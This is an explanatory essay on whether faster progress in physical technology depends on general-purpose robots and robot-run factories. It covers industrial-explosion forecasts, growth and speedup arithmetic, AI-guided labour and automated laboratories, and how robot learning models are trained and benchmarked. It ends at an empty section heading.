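# Robots and self-replicating industry as the condition for faster progress in physical technology

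## What does it mean to say that physical technology waits on robots?

Artificial intelligence (AI) may learn to do most of the thinking in scientific research well before machines can do most of the manual work. Software and mathematics could then advance quickly, because research in them needs only computers. Medicines, batteries, aircraft and power stations would advance more slowly, because people would still have to test them physically and build the plants that make them. Several researchers therefore expect much physical technology to speed up only after robots can do manual jobs and robot-run factories can build more robots and factories.

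An *intelligence explosion* is rapid, self-reinforcing growth in AI capability once AI does the research that improves AI. The idea goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good in the 1950s and 1960s. An *industrial explosion* is the same kind of growth in physical production, once machines can build more machines without human labour. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, an Oxford institute that studies the effects of AI, describe how an industrial explosion might follow an intelligence explosion. They present the piece as a rough research note.

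### The argument step by step

The argument has four steps. (1) AI automates cognitive work before manual work. (2) Developing new physical technology also takes manual work, because people must run experiments, make the equipment for them, and then build pilot plants and factories. (3) The supply of workers and existing industrial facilities limits how much of this work can happen at once, however good the designs are. (4) A large acceleration therefore has to wait for general-purpose robots, which can do a wide range of manual jobs without separate engineering for each one, and for factories where these robots build more robots and more factories.

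Suppose an AI system proposes ten thousand new battery chemistries in an afternoon. Technicians still have to mix the materials, assemble cells, and charge and discharge them for months. If one chemistry passes these tests, a company needs a pilot line and then a factory, and the factory needs machine tools from other factories. The AI could reduce the number of failures by picking better candidates, but that would not increase the supply of test benches or machine tools.

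*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes several things that slow research of this kind. Research uses physical labour, and if that grows more slowly than cognitive labour, it holds progress back more and more. Research also uses laboratory equipment and pilot plants, and extra AI researchers add less and less while the stock of equipment stays the same. Some experiments also have to run one after another or simply take time, as drug trials in people do. Robots would ease the shortage of labour and, through the factories they run, the shortage of equipment. They would do little to shorten the experiments, since a trial that follows patients for five years takes five years with or without robots. Even if all four steps hold, then, some physical technology waits on something other than robots.

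The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would raise growth dramatically on its own. Automating research would speed up the change but might not bring it about alone. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours makes a related argument in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. Without robots, extra AI workers would eventually run out of useful things to do. Once everyone had the equivalent of a hundred PhDs checking each small decision, one more AI chip would earn less than it costs to make, and robotics would become the most profitable activity in the world.

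It is an open question how strongly to read "waits." Davidson and Hadshar say only that some types of technological progress might not accelerate until the industrial explosion has begun. MacAskill and Moorhouse, after listing the obstacles, still expect a century's worth of progress in less than a decade, partly because overall progress is an average over many fields. These views are compatible, because the average could rise very fast while new aircraft or power stations lagged far behind.

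### Why industry would start later and grow more slowly

Davidson and Hadshar give one set of reasons for the order of the two explosions and another for their speed.

One reason to expect AI to automate cognitive work before physical work is that cognitive jobs, and AI research in particular, cover a narrower range of tasks than manual jobs do. Cognitive jobs also leave records (documents, meeting notes, perhaps screen recordings) from which an AI can learn, whereas data on physical tasks are expensive to gather. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large AI model, while the largest robot dataset reported by then held about one year of recordings. Cognitive work also happens inside a computer, so an AI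 doing it doesn't have to handle objects that slip, jam or wear out.

Davidson and Hadshar compare how fast AI and robots are improving. The number of calculations that a dollar of AI chips buys doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less. Because these gains multiply, together they would double the AI work that a dollar buys in about eight months. That is faster than even the optimistic end of their guess for robots, which is a doubling every one to four years. Chips alone would not clearly outpace robots, since two years falls within that range. The comparison is also loose because the range for robots rests on prices, and cheaper robots are not necessarily more dexterous. The bank Goldman Sachs estimated that robot costs had recently fallen by 40 per cent a year, after forecasting falls of only 15 to 20 per cent.

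Ease of copying probably matters more than any of these rates. Once a company has trained a powerful AI system, it can run millions of copies at once, whereas a company that has perfected a humanoid (a robot of roughly human shape) needs years to make millions. Building a complex factory also takes longer than training an AI system, which currently takes months.

In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger for physical industry than for software, even if industrial growth is slower. According to 80,000 Hours, a loop that runs on algorithms alone would probably fade quite soon, because better algorithms depend on new ideas, which become harder to find. The industrial loop depends instead on what economists call constant returns to scale, meaning that twice as many workers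 with twice as many tools and factories make about twice as much. This assumption has empirical support, and if it holds, the growth could continue until it met physical limits.

Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human labour, which might bring a one-time, roughly tenfold increase in physical output. The second stage is fully autonomous robot factories, and the third is nanotechnology, in which atomic-scale machines do the building. In their account, machines in many factories would reproduce collectively by making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, rather than each robot assembling a copy of itself. Few of these machines would need to look human in the long run.

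The order is a forecast and could be wrong. One reader of the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that general-purpose robots might already be in wide use when an intelligence explosion begins. The reader cited Tesla, which has a large fleet of cars on the road and lacks only AI good enough to drive them. If robots followed that pattern, part of the manufacturing delay would already be over by then.

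### Capital, doubling time and the experience curve

*Capital* means the durable things used in production: buildings, machines, vehicles, power plants, robots and computers. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, is his term for AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost.) Extra capital helps only up to a point today, because a second factory needs a second workforce. Robots would change this because they are both capital and workers, so industry could manufacture its own workforce. Nearly all the dramatic growth figures depend on *full automation*, the strong assumption that machines can do every task needed to produce more machines.

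Those figures are usually continuous growth rates, which work like interest that compounds at every instant. A quantity that starts at Q and grows at rate g reaches Q × e^(gt) after t years. It doubles when gt equals the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, so the *doubling time* is 0.69 divided by g. In his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder calculates that a fully automated economy using American production methods, with its plants running day and night and all its output reinvested, could grow at 0.59 a year, doubling in about 1.2 years. Because of compounding, that rate would increase output by roughly 80 per cent in one year and multiply it about 365 times in ten. An economy growing at 0.02 a year takes about 35 years to double.

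A fixed growth rate gives a fixed doubling time, but the doubling time might shrink because of the *experience curve*. In many industries, unit cost has fallen by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubled. For the economy as a whole, Davidson and Hadshar use a figure of three doublings to halve the cost, or a fall of about 21 per cent per doubling. If robots and the other machines became twice as easy to make, their growth rate would double and the time to the next doubling would halve. How quickly this would happen is uncertain, because Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data on robots and had to use data from other industries.

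### When, how many, and how fast

People who argue about robots and growth are often answering different questions. They may be asking when robots will be able to do most manual work, how quickly factories could produce capable robots once a design existed, or how fast industry would grow after machines did every task in it. The answers depend on different evidence, and a good answer to one question can leave the others unanswered.

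When robots will become capable depends on dexterity, control and how robots learn, so the date can't be calculated from quantities of steel or factory space. Binder is confident about growth, but writes that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Later in his series, he asks whether engineers with such an AI would know what machines to build in place of human labour. He thinks they probably would, and he treats this question separately from the delay caused by having too few machines. But his answer assumes that the AI already exists, so it doesn't help date the arrival of either AGI or capable robots.

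Denain and Rivière (2026) address manufacturing most directly in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from the research organisation Epoch AI. They suppose that robot abilities have already improved sharply, then examine factories and the supply of components. They assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that help to build robots. Binder's figure of 1.2 years instead applies to the end of the process, when no human labour remains and the economy has already shifted towards the heavy industries that reproduce capital fastest.

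Three doubling times are easy to confuse because they measure different things. The world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years, according to Davidson and Hadshar. Binder's automated economy doubles in 1.2 years, but that figure is no guide to growth in the present decade. Denain and Rivière estimate that yearly production of humanoids doubled about every six months between 2022 and 2025. That rate is little evidence of how fast industry could expand if robots did the work, because output in 2025 was only about 16,000, most buyers wanted the humanoids for research or marketing, and an enormous industry staffed by people supplied the parts.

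People also make the opposite mistake, treating doubts about capable robots as doubts about growth. Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen. "That may be right," he adds, "but it is a claim about technology rather than economics." His argument fairly identifies the source of the disagreement, at least for physical production, but it gives no reason to expect full automation soon.

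### Who holds which view

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), makes one of the faster forecasts. She expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop things like molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two of starting work. Epoch AI replies that almost nobody has estimated how long any particular technology of this sort would take, even with very capable AI. Some readers of Davidson and Hadshar also suspect that a superintelligent AI would skip the clumsy robots and go straight to nanotechnology.

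Davidson and Hadshar expect a definite lag, followed by very fast growth. Binder concludes that robots are "probably not the bottleneck" once AI can do remote work, though he allows several years for building enough of them. According to 80,000 Hours, people with a background in mathematics or computer science tend to expect an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, with industry accelerating afterwards, while those from economics more often expect chips and robots to drive a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years.

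Many economists do not expect explosive growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a paper they mark as very preliminary, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that weak links would limit growth, because slowly improving tasks hold back total output when other tasks cannot replace them. The review *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) rates explosive growth as plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but finds high confidence unwarranted and lists physical bottlenecks in production among the open questions.

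Roboticists mostly argue about when general-purpose robots will arrive. Rodney Brooks, one of the best known, doubts that today's humanoids will learn real dexterity. Goldberg accepts that general-purpose robots will come eventually but asks when, and he suspects that the public and investors may not be willing to wait long.

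## What could AI speed up in the physical world before capable robots exist?

A physical research project consists of thinking, building, running experiments and waiting. Without robots, AI can take over only the thinking. But better thinking can reduce the physical work a project needs, and AI can advise the people who do that work.

### How much faster would one project go?

Suppose a project takes ten years, with six years of thinking followed by four of physical work. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, those six years shrink to about three weeks and the project takes 4.06 years, which is only about 2.5 times faster. Even instant thinking would barely improve on this, because the four years of physical work would remain. Halving the time for physical work as well would cut the total to 2.06 years, almost five times faster than the original. In general, if a project needs T years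 of thinking and P years of physical work, making the thinking a times faster and the physical work b times faster reduces the total to T/a + P/b years. Computer scientists use the same arithmetic, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

This calculation assumes that thinking and physical work never overlap, but researchers often think while experiments run. If three of the six years of thinking overlap with the physical work, the project takes seven years before any speedup. Making the thinking 100 times faster then makes the project only about 1.7 times faster.

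The calculation also assumes that the faster project needs the same experiments, so it may understate what AI could do. In Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, Brad Ringeisen, director of the Innovative Genomics Institute, a genome-editing centre, says "we fail 90 percent of the time." At that rate, a team needs ten attempts on average to get one success. If AI could raise the success rate to one in five, the team would need only five, which would halve the physical work without any new robots. Collecting better data to train the AI would itself take physical work, though, and Ringeisen worries that researchers will use whatever data already exist because better data cost more.

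Faster thinking can also add to the experiments waiting to be done. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), biologists describe giving OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro data from their work on immune cells. They judge that it could have led them to the likely mechanism within minutes, but it also suggested several experiments that they will need to do before they can publish. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden used AI to generate 1,933 hypotheses about yeast and 16 amino acids, according to The Brighter Side's *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*. They then selected hypotheses about just five of the amino acids for the laboratory's robots to test.

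### What different technologies wait for

Robots would help where a shortage of labor causes the delay, as when pouring foundations or preparing samples, but they can't make a cell divide faster.

| Project | Delays that more hands would shorten | Delays that they would not |
|---|---|---|
| Chip plant | Construction, making and installing machine tools, repairs | The time each batch of chips spends in processing, and adjustments that depend on the previous batch |
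| Fusion or other new power plant | Making components, construction, maintenance | Ageing of materials under heat and radiation, and tests on one machine that must come before the design of the next |
| Laboratory biology | Measuring liquids, preparing samples, loading instruments | Cell growth, chemical reactions, ageing of animals |
| Clinical trial | Enrolling patients, running clinics, collecting data | The time before a benefit or side effect appears |

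The case that faster progress depends on robots is strongest for chip plants and power stations, because construction accounts for so much of their delay. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that a new factory takes one to two years to build, and note that people have built very ambitious ones in less than a year when they really tried. A government or a rich company could therefore speed up a few important plants today by moving workers and equipment from other projects. It could not speed up every plant this way, because each one would take workers away from the others.

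A new kind of reactor also needs a sequence of test machines. Good simulations might let engineers skip some of them, but they have to build and run each of the others before they can learn from it.

Laboratory biology needs little construction, and its delays are mostly short but recur in every round of experiments. Clinical trials, by contrast, require years of follow-up that extra staff cannot shorten. AI might help by finding an early sign, such as a change in the blood, that predicts how patients will fare later. Researchers would still have to check that sign against long-term results at least once before relying on it. Trials of a treatment that slows human ageing would be especially hard to speed up, since the outcome that matters may take decades to appear.

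### AI-directed human labour

Before robots can replace manual workers, AI might make those workers much more productive. This is the first stage of the industrial explosion that Davidson and Hadshar describe. Workers would wear phones or other sensors with cameras and microphones, and an AI would watch what each person did and give advice in real time. It would also use the recordings to improve how whole factories run, and it would coordinate large projects, adjusting plans as work progressed. Davidson and Hadshar expect this stage to come early because it requires only advances in cognitive ability, but they say its speed would depend on regulation and on how readily people adapt.

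Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI could increase physical output about tenfold before capable robots exist. They multiply a factor of 2 from more productive workers, a factor of 3 from better-run organisations, and a factor of 2 from additional manual workers, as AI takes over office jobs and people move into manual work. The product is 12, which they round to about 10.

The figure for better workers comes from studies of how much output varies among people doing the same job, usually a manual one. In one study, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the mean. If output follows a bell curve, a worker three standard deviations above the mean, roughly the best in 700, produces 1.6 times the mean. A similar study implies 1.9 times. Davidson and Hadshar round up partly because AI might make people more productive than today's best workers.

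These studies measure how much workers differ, not how much a worker improves with instruction. Some of the difference comes from strength, steadiness or years of practice, which advice through an earpiece can't supply. On the other hand, a bell curve could understate the differences if a few workers are far better than everyone else. Davidson and Hadshar cite another study that measured performance in dollars and found that three standard deviations corresponded to 25 times the median.

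The estimate for better-run organisations is based on three papers about how much productivity varies between firms. Raising a firm's productivity by two standard deviations would multiply it by between 1.7 and 3.7. The estimate uses two standard deviations rather than three because AI would be slow to improve a firm's equipment without advanced robotics. But firms also differ in location, in what they make and in the prices they can charge, and an AI manager could not copy all of those advantages. The estimate that the manual workforce could double is not based on a study. About as many people would have to move into manual work as already do it, which is conceivable in a rich country with many office workers but much harder worldwide, where manual workers far outnumber office workers.

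Multiplying the numbers together also counts some gains twice, since the best firms are the best partly because they employ the best workers. New workers also need tools and space. As a rough rule, economists often assume that output rises with the amount of labour raised to a power of about 0.6 when equipment stays fixed, so twice as many workers would produce only about 1.5 times as much. Combining that number with the low ends of the two sets of studies gives 1.6 × 1.7 × 1.5, or about 4. The high ends of the bell-curve studies and the firm studies, with a full doubling from extra workers, give 1.9 × 3.7 × 2, or about 14. Tenfold is possible on these numbers, but the overlap between workers and firms makes a smaller gain more likely. Equipment can also limit the gain, since a furnace that already runs at full capacity will produce little more however well its operators are advised.

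Even the full tenfold gain would not shorten the waiting. Suppose that two of the four physical years in the imaginary project are hands-on work and the other two are waiting. If AI direction made the hands-on work ten times faster, and the thinking was already 100 times faster, the project would take 2.26 years, two of them spent waiting. Overall, it would be about 4.4 times as fast as it was originally.

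### A trial of AI guidance in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI could guide untrained people through real laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

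Participants worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid to growing human cells, and together they resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues gave participants goals but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods themselves and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

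Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2 per cent) completed all three central tasks, the study's main outcome, as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference was not significant. In the LLM group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that LLMs made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are also consistent with no benefit.

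Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may teach skills such as sterile technique better than text. But the models' advice was also sometimes wrong. When participants had to assemble pieces of DNA, the models often gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

The trial is weak evidence against Davidson and Hadshar's estimate. So few people finished that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Participants also had to type their questions, and 40 per cent of the LLM group never uploaded an image, whereas Davidson and Hadshar imagine an AI that watches constantly and corrects mistakes as they happen. Workers who already know their jobs might make better use of advice than novices. The models tested are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues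 caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate of what frontier AI could enable. The trial does show that an AI's high scores on written biology tests don't guarantee that people using it will do skilled lab work.

### Automated laboratories

Some laboratories already automate much of their manual work, using robot arms and instruments that engineers have set up for particular procedures. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks's automated laboratory in Boston. They wanted to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells.

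GPT-5 designed plates of small test reactions, with 78 different mixtures per plate, each in four copies. Software checked that the laboratory could carry out each design. Robots then dispensed the ingredients, left the mixtures to react for about 20 hours, and measured the protein by its fluorescence. GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. In six rounds over six months, the laboratory ran more than 580 plates and tested 36,000 mixtures. The cheapest made the test protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the best published figure of $698. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory had set that benchmark, called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

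People still did a good deal of the work. Ginkgo staff wrote all the instructions for the robots and prepared, loaded and unloaded the materials. When some ingredients came out of solution, staff tested the liquids by hand and changed the recipes. The headline price comes from follow-up tests in two-millilitre tubes, which staff handled manually. Performance jumped in the fourth round, when GPT-5 gained internet access and a preprint describing the rival recipe. But staff had also just improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from GPT-5.

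It is also unclear how far the recipe generalises. When Smith and colleagues tried one of their best mixtures on twelve other proteins, only six appeared in amounts visible on a standard gel test. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that it has shown the improvement for only one protein and one production system.

The experiment's six rounds of 20-hour reactions would have taken five days if all the plates in each round had reacted at once. The project took six months, so the reactions accounted for only a small part of the time. More machines, more staff or better preparation could have shortened the rest. Smith and colleagues also report that materials, rather than staff, make up most of the cost of experiments in such laboratories, so cheap robot labour alone would not make the experiments cheap.

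Better scheduling can speed up physical work on the same machines. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoDNA, a system in which AI agents plan DNA experiments and control more than 20 instruments. Nature published the results in early November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026). In one test, the agents ran similar procedures side by side, which cut the total time from 1,435 minutes to 399. The comparison somewhat overstates the system's advantage, since a competent technician might also have run the procedures side by side.

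The A-Lab in Berkeley, which mixes and bakes powders to make new materials, works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to Scientific American. But the robots can't always recover when a rack jams or a sample spills at night, so a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the fault remotely. People have also had to check the results. The A-Lab team reported in 2023 that it had made dozens of new materials within days, but outside researchers questioned whether they were new. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recounts that the team published a correction in January 2026 revising its claims about novelty and successful synthesis.

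None of these laboratories needed a general-purpose robot. Engineers can automate a procedure without one if the procedure uses standard containers and is repeated often enough to justify the effort. Many procedures in chemistry and biology meet these conditions, but building a reactor or repairing an unfamiliar machine does not. Even the drug company Recursion, whose robots can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, still has to put its drug candidates through clinical trials.

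### Reaching powerful technology without robot factories

A sufficiently capable AI might not need robot-run industry. It could design something small and powerful, then order DNA, chemicals and parts from existing suppliers, rent time in automated laboratories, and pay people to do the rest. Davidson and Hadshar mention in an aside that AI might develop advanced nanotechnology quickly without an industrial explosion happening first. Andrew Beam, chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, told Scientific American that most discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize "are not throughput-limited; they are intelligence-limited," which would make intelligence more important than laboratory capacity. Beam has an interest in this claim because his company builds AI for scientific reasoning. Even if he is right, a discovery still has to be developed into a working technology.

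For this route to be fast, the AI would have to predict from theory and simulation most of what researchers now learn by trial and error. Otherwise it would have to wait for instruments, as researchers do. Existing instruments would also have to be precise enough, their owners would have to accept the work, and suppliers would have to sell what the design required. In the Ginkgo experiment, GPT-5 proposed enzymes that might have reduced costs, but the team could not buy most of them. A more capable AI might have found substitutes or designed a way to make the enzymes, although making them would have added physical steps.

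How much AI could speed up a technology also depends on how much material it requires. A new medicine may work in doses of a few milligrams, so existing plants might be able to supply millions of patients, but a new kind of power station needs thousands of tonnes of steel and concrete, however clever the design. AI working through existing laboratories could therefore transform heavy industry only if the first product could copy itself, as some very small machines might. A laboratory might then need to make only one working sample, but nobody knows how many failed attempts that would take.

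## How do robots learn manual work, and how well do they do it now?

Factories have used robots since the early 1960s, mainly for jobs that repeat the same movement thousands of times. By 2024 China alone had more than two million of them at work, mostly mechanical arms, according to HuffPost Greece's *Κίνα*. These arms are very precise, and one model from the manufacturer Elite Robots (2026) can return to the same position within 0.02 millimetres, less than the width of a human hair.

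An arm of this kind follows a fixed program. An engineer records a series of positions, sets the speed between them and specifies when the gripper closes. Other machinery has to deliver every part to the same spot, because the gripper will miss a part that lies two centimetres to the left. Engineers can add cameras to correct for small shifts, but they have to plan for each kind of shift in advance. This work is worthwhile in a car plant that makes one door for years, but often not in a small factory that keeps changing products. A fixed arm can finish a loading cycle in as little as ten seconds, yet small and medium-sized manufacturers still do much of their loading by hand because ordinary arms can't adapt directly when the tools change, as City News Service reports in *New Labor Clocks In*.

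The newer approach replaces the written program with a neural network, which engineers train on recordings of people doing the work. The network turns camera images into movements, so a part can be in a different place each time. The arms have changed much less. Elite Robots supplied the same precise arms for tests of GEN-1, one of the most capable learned systems of 2026.

### Collecting demonstrations

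People usually record a task by *teleoperation*, controlling the robot from a distance, often with virtual-reality equipment. Each recording pairs the camera images and joint positions at every instant with the movement the operator made next. Operators repeat the task with different objects and starting positions so the network can't succeed by memorising one motion.

An hour of this data takes an hour of a trained operator's time and ties up a robot. Operators also work more slowly than people using their own hands because, as Generalist AI's *GEN-1* explains, they can't feel what the robot touches, they often can't see it well, and the robot responds with a delay. Generalist, the American start-up that built GEN-1, therefore collects most of its data without robots. It has gathered more than half a million hours by giving people cheap wearable devices that record their hands during ordinary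 activities.

That is about 57 years of continuous recording, while the largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of in 2025 held about one year. If recordings of people are a good substitute for robot data, the shortage has eased considerably. They may be only a partial substitute, because a robot's gripper doesn't move like a hand, and some roboticists think the lack of touch data matters more than the number of hours. The total is also still less than a thousandth of the 100,000 years in Goldberg's comparison with language models.

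### Training a vision-language-action model

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American company Physical Intelligence builds one. The company starts with Gemma 3, a Google model with four billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that has already learned from images and text, so it can recognise a frying pan before anyone connects it to a robot. The company then attaches a smaller network of 860 million parameters, the "action expert", which produces commands for the joints and grippers.

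Next, they train the combined model to imitate recorded movements. The model receives recent camera images and joint positions, o, and an instruction, c, such as "clean up the kitchen," and learns to predict a, the short stretch of movement that came next in the recording. Training adjusts the parameters to maximize the average of log π(a | o, c), where π(a | o, c) is the probability the model assigns to the recorded movement. When the model controls a robot, the robot carries out part of the predicted movement, takes new images and gets a new prediction, so it can respond if a cup slips.

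Imitation is hard because people do the same task in different ways. If half the operators reach around a cup to the left and half to the right, the average of their movements goes straight through the cup. The action expert uses a technique called flow matching to avoid this averaging. It starts with random numbers and refines them in steps into one complete movement, which may go left one time and right another.

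People also differ in skill, so Ai and colleagues label their recordings with the time taken, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. The model can then learn from clumsy or failed attempts without copying them, because users can ask for fast, high-quality work with no mistakes. The instructions can also include a picture, generated by a separate model, of how the scene should look after the next step. Physical Intelligence considers this training recipe more important than the network's design, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

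Large models can be too slow to control fingers in real time. Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, therefore divides the work between two networks in *Helix*. The slower one interprets the scene and the instruction, while the faster one updates the robot's movements 200 times a second.

### Practising in simulation

A robot in a computer simulation can practise thousands of times faster than a real one, and nothing breaks when it falls. Figure trained its software for balance and whole-body movement entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 environments at once, according to *Introducing Helix 02*. The engineers varied the physical conditions between environments. A controller that copes with all of these conditions has a good chance of working in the real world, even though none of the simulations matches it exactly.

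Simulation works less well for handling objects. A robot that does a task easily in a simulator can fail at it in reality because of friction, soft materials or lighting, which roboticists call the *reality gap*. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* uses this gap to explain why a robot that performs parkour can't wash dishes. Walking and jumping depend mostly on the robot's own body, which engineers can measure and simulate well, while washing dishes depends on wet plates, sponges and leftover food, which are harder to simulate.

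Simulation can still help with soft objects if engineers combine it with real data. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes an independent researcher's entry in a garment-folding competition at a major robotics conference. His system placed first of 62 teams in the simulated round and second in the final with real robots. To transfer the system from simulation to real robots, Larchenko aligned the real cameras with the simulated ones, varied the training images heavily and added human corrections. He built the system under time pressure and did not test which of these measures were necessary.

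### Improving by trial and error

A robot that only imitates can do no better than its demonstrations, and small errors can carry it into positions that no demonstration covered. With *reinforcement learning*, the robot also practices the task, and training makes the movements that led to success more likely. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence does this with real robots.

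The robot first attempts a task many times. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct a mistake. A second network then learns to estimate from the images how many steps remain until the task is complete. Suppose it estimates that 400 steps remain, and 50 steps later it estimates 300. The robot has come 100 steps closer to finishing in only 50 steps, so this stretch of movement scores 100 − 50 = +50. If the second estimate had been 380, the robot would have come only 20 steps closer, and the score would be 20 − 50 = −30.

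Roboticists call this score the *advantage*. Amin and colleagues label a movement "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold and "negative" otherwise, except that they count every human correction as positive. They train the VLA on all the movements and their labels. After training, they always ask it for positive movements. The VLA can therefore learn from failed attempts, which in plain imitation would have to be discarded to avoid the risk of copying them.

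The method produced large gains from fairly little practice. After two rounds of 300 attempts, the robots folded 50 per cent more T-shirts and shorts per hour. Assembling cardboard boxes took more practice, with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human corrections in each round. After two rounds, the robots completed twice as many boxes per hour. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes another trial-and-error experiment, in which success rates on four tasks rose from about 30 to about 90 per cent within 200 attempts.

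People still do much of the work of training robots. They judge the attempts, correct mistakes and put everything back in place for the next try. If every attempt took the full ten minutes allowed, one round of practice at box assembly would occupy a robot for 160 hours. A company can spread those hours over several robots and copy the finished model to all of them, but robots in a factory with hundreds of different manual tasks would need a great deal of practice unless skills carried over from one task to another.

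### The strongest results so far

Recent tests differ in how much practice the robot had and how unfamiliar its surroundings were. The table compares two models from Physical Intelligence, one from Generalist and one from Figure. The data on Physical Intelligence's models come from Amin and colleagues and from the company's *π0.7* (2026). Generalist's data come from Generalist AI, and Figure's come from *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). Each company tested its own model.

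| Model | Tasks and robot | Practice on the task | Reported result | New to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π∗0.6 | Laundry, cardboard boxes and espresso; two fixed arms with simple grippers | Demonstrations, then hundreds of attempts | At least 90 per cent success, except on varied laundry | Many different garments; an unfamiliar home in one long run |
| π0.7 | Laundry; two heavy industrial arms | None with these arms | Same success rate as expert operators using these arms for the first time | Folding laundry with these arms |
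| GEN-1 | Boxes, phones and robot vacuum cleaners; robot arms | About one hour of robot data per task | 99 per cent average success | Unexpected positions of objects, but not the tasks |
| Helix 2.5 | Tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds; humanoid | None in these homes | 56 per cent of whole tasks completed | 30 homes |

Generalist's average of 99 per cent covers three tasks, on which its previous model scored 50, 81 and 62 per cent. The robots also worked for long runs without human intervention, folding 86 T-shirts and more than 200 boxes, and packing blocks more than 1,800 times. Generalist acknowledges that other tasks did not reach 99 per cent, and that some jobs would need higher reliability or speed than GEN-1 offers.

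GEN-1 is also fast by the standards of learned systems. It folds a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 seconds for earlier models. Its time is measured from the first touch to the finished fold, so it excludes fetching the cardboard and putting the box away. Amin and colleagues timed a longer job that included labeling and stacking the box, with a limit of ten minutes. Because the tasks differ, we can't tell from these results how much faster GEN-1 would be on a packing line, and neither result includes a human packer's speed.

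π0.7 did something that earlier models could not. Physical Intelligence had collected its laundry data with small, light arms, but the model could also fold laundry with much heavier arms that needed different movements. Its success rate matched that of operators with an average of 375 hours of teleoperation experience, who were also using the heavy arms for the first time. This is a comparison with people working through an awkward machine. Someone folding by hand would do far better.

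The same model had more trouble when asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer. The robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, and after several rounds of coaching the company trained it to generate those instructions itself. Engineers later found in the training data two recordings of robots closing air fryers, along with some related data from another laboratory. So the appliance was not completely new to the model, although the recordings showed quite different movements.

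Figure's test is the closest of the four to what a general-purpose robot would face, because it used unfamiliar homes and counted a trial as successful only if the robot finished the whole task. The robot failed in 44 per cent of trials, so a household would still need someone to finish those jobs. A version of the model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour succeeded in only 9 per cent. Recordings of people therefore seem to help robots cope with new places, which makes Generalist's half a million hours of data look more valuable.

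### Tests by other researchers

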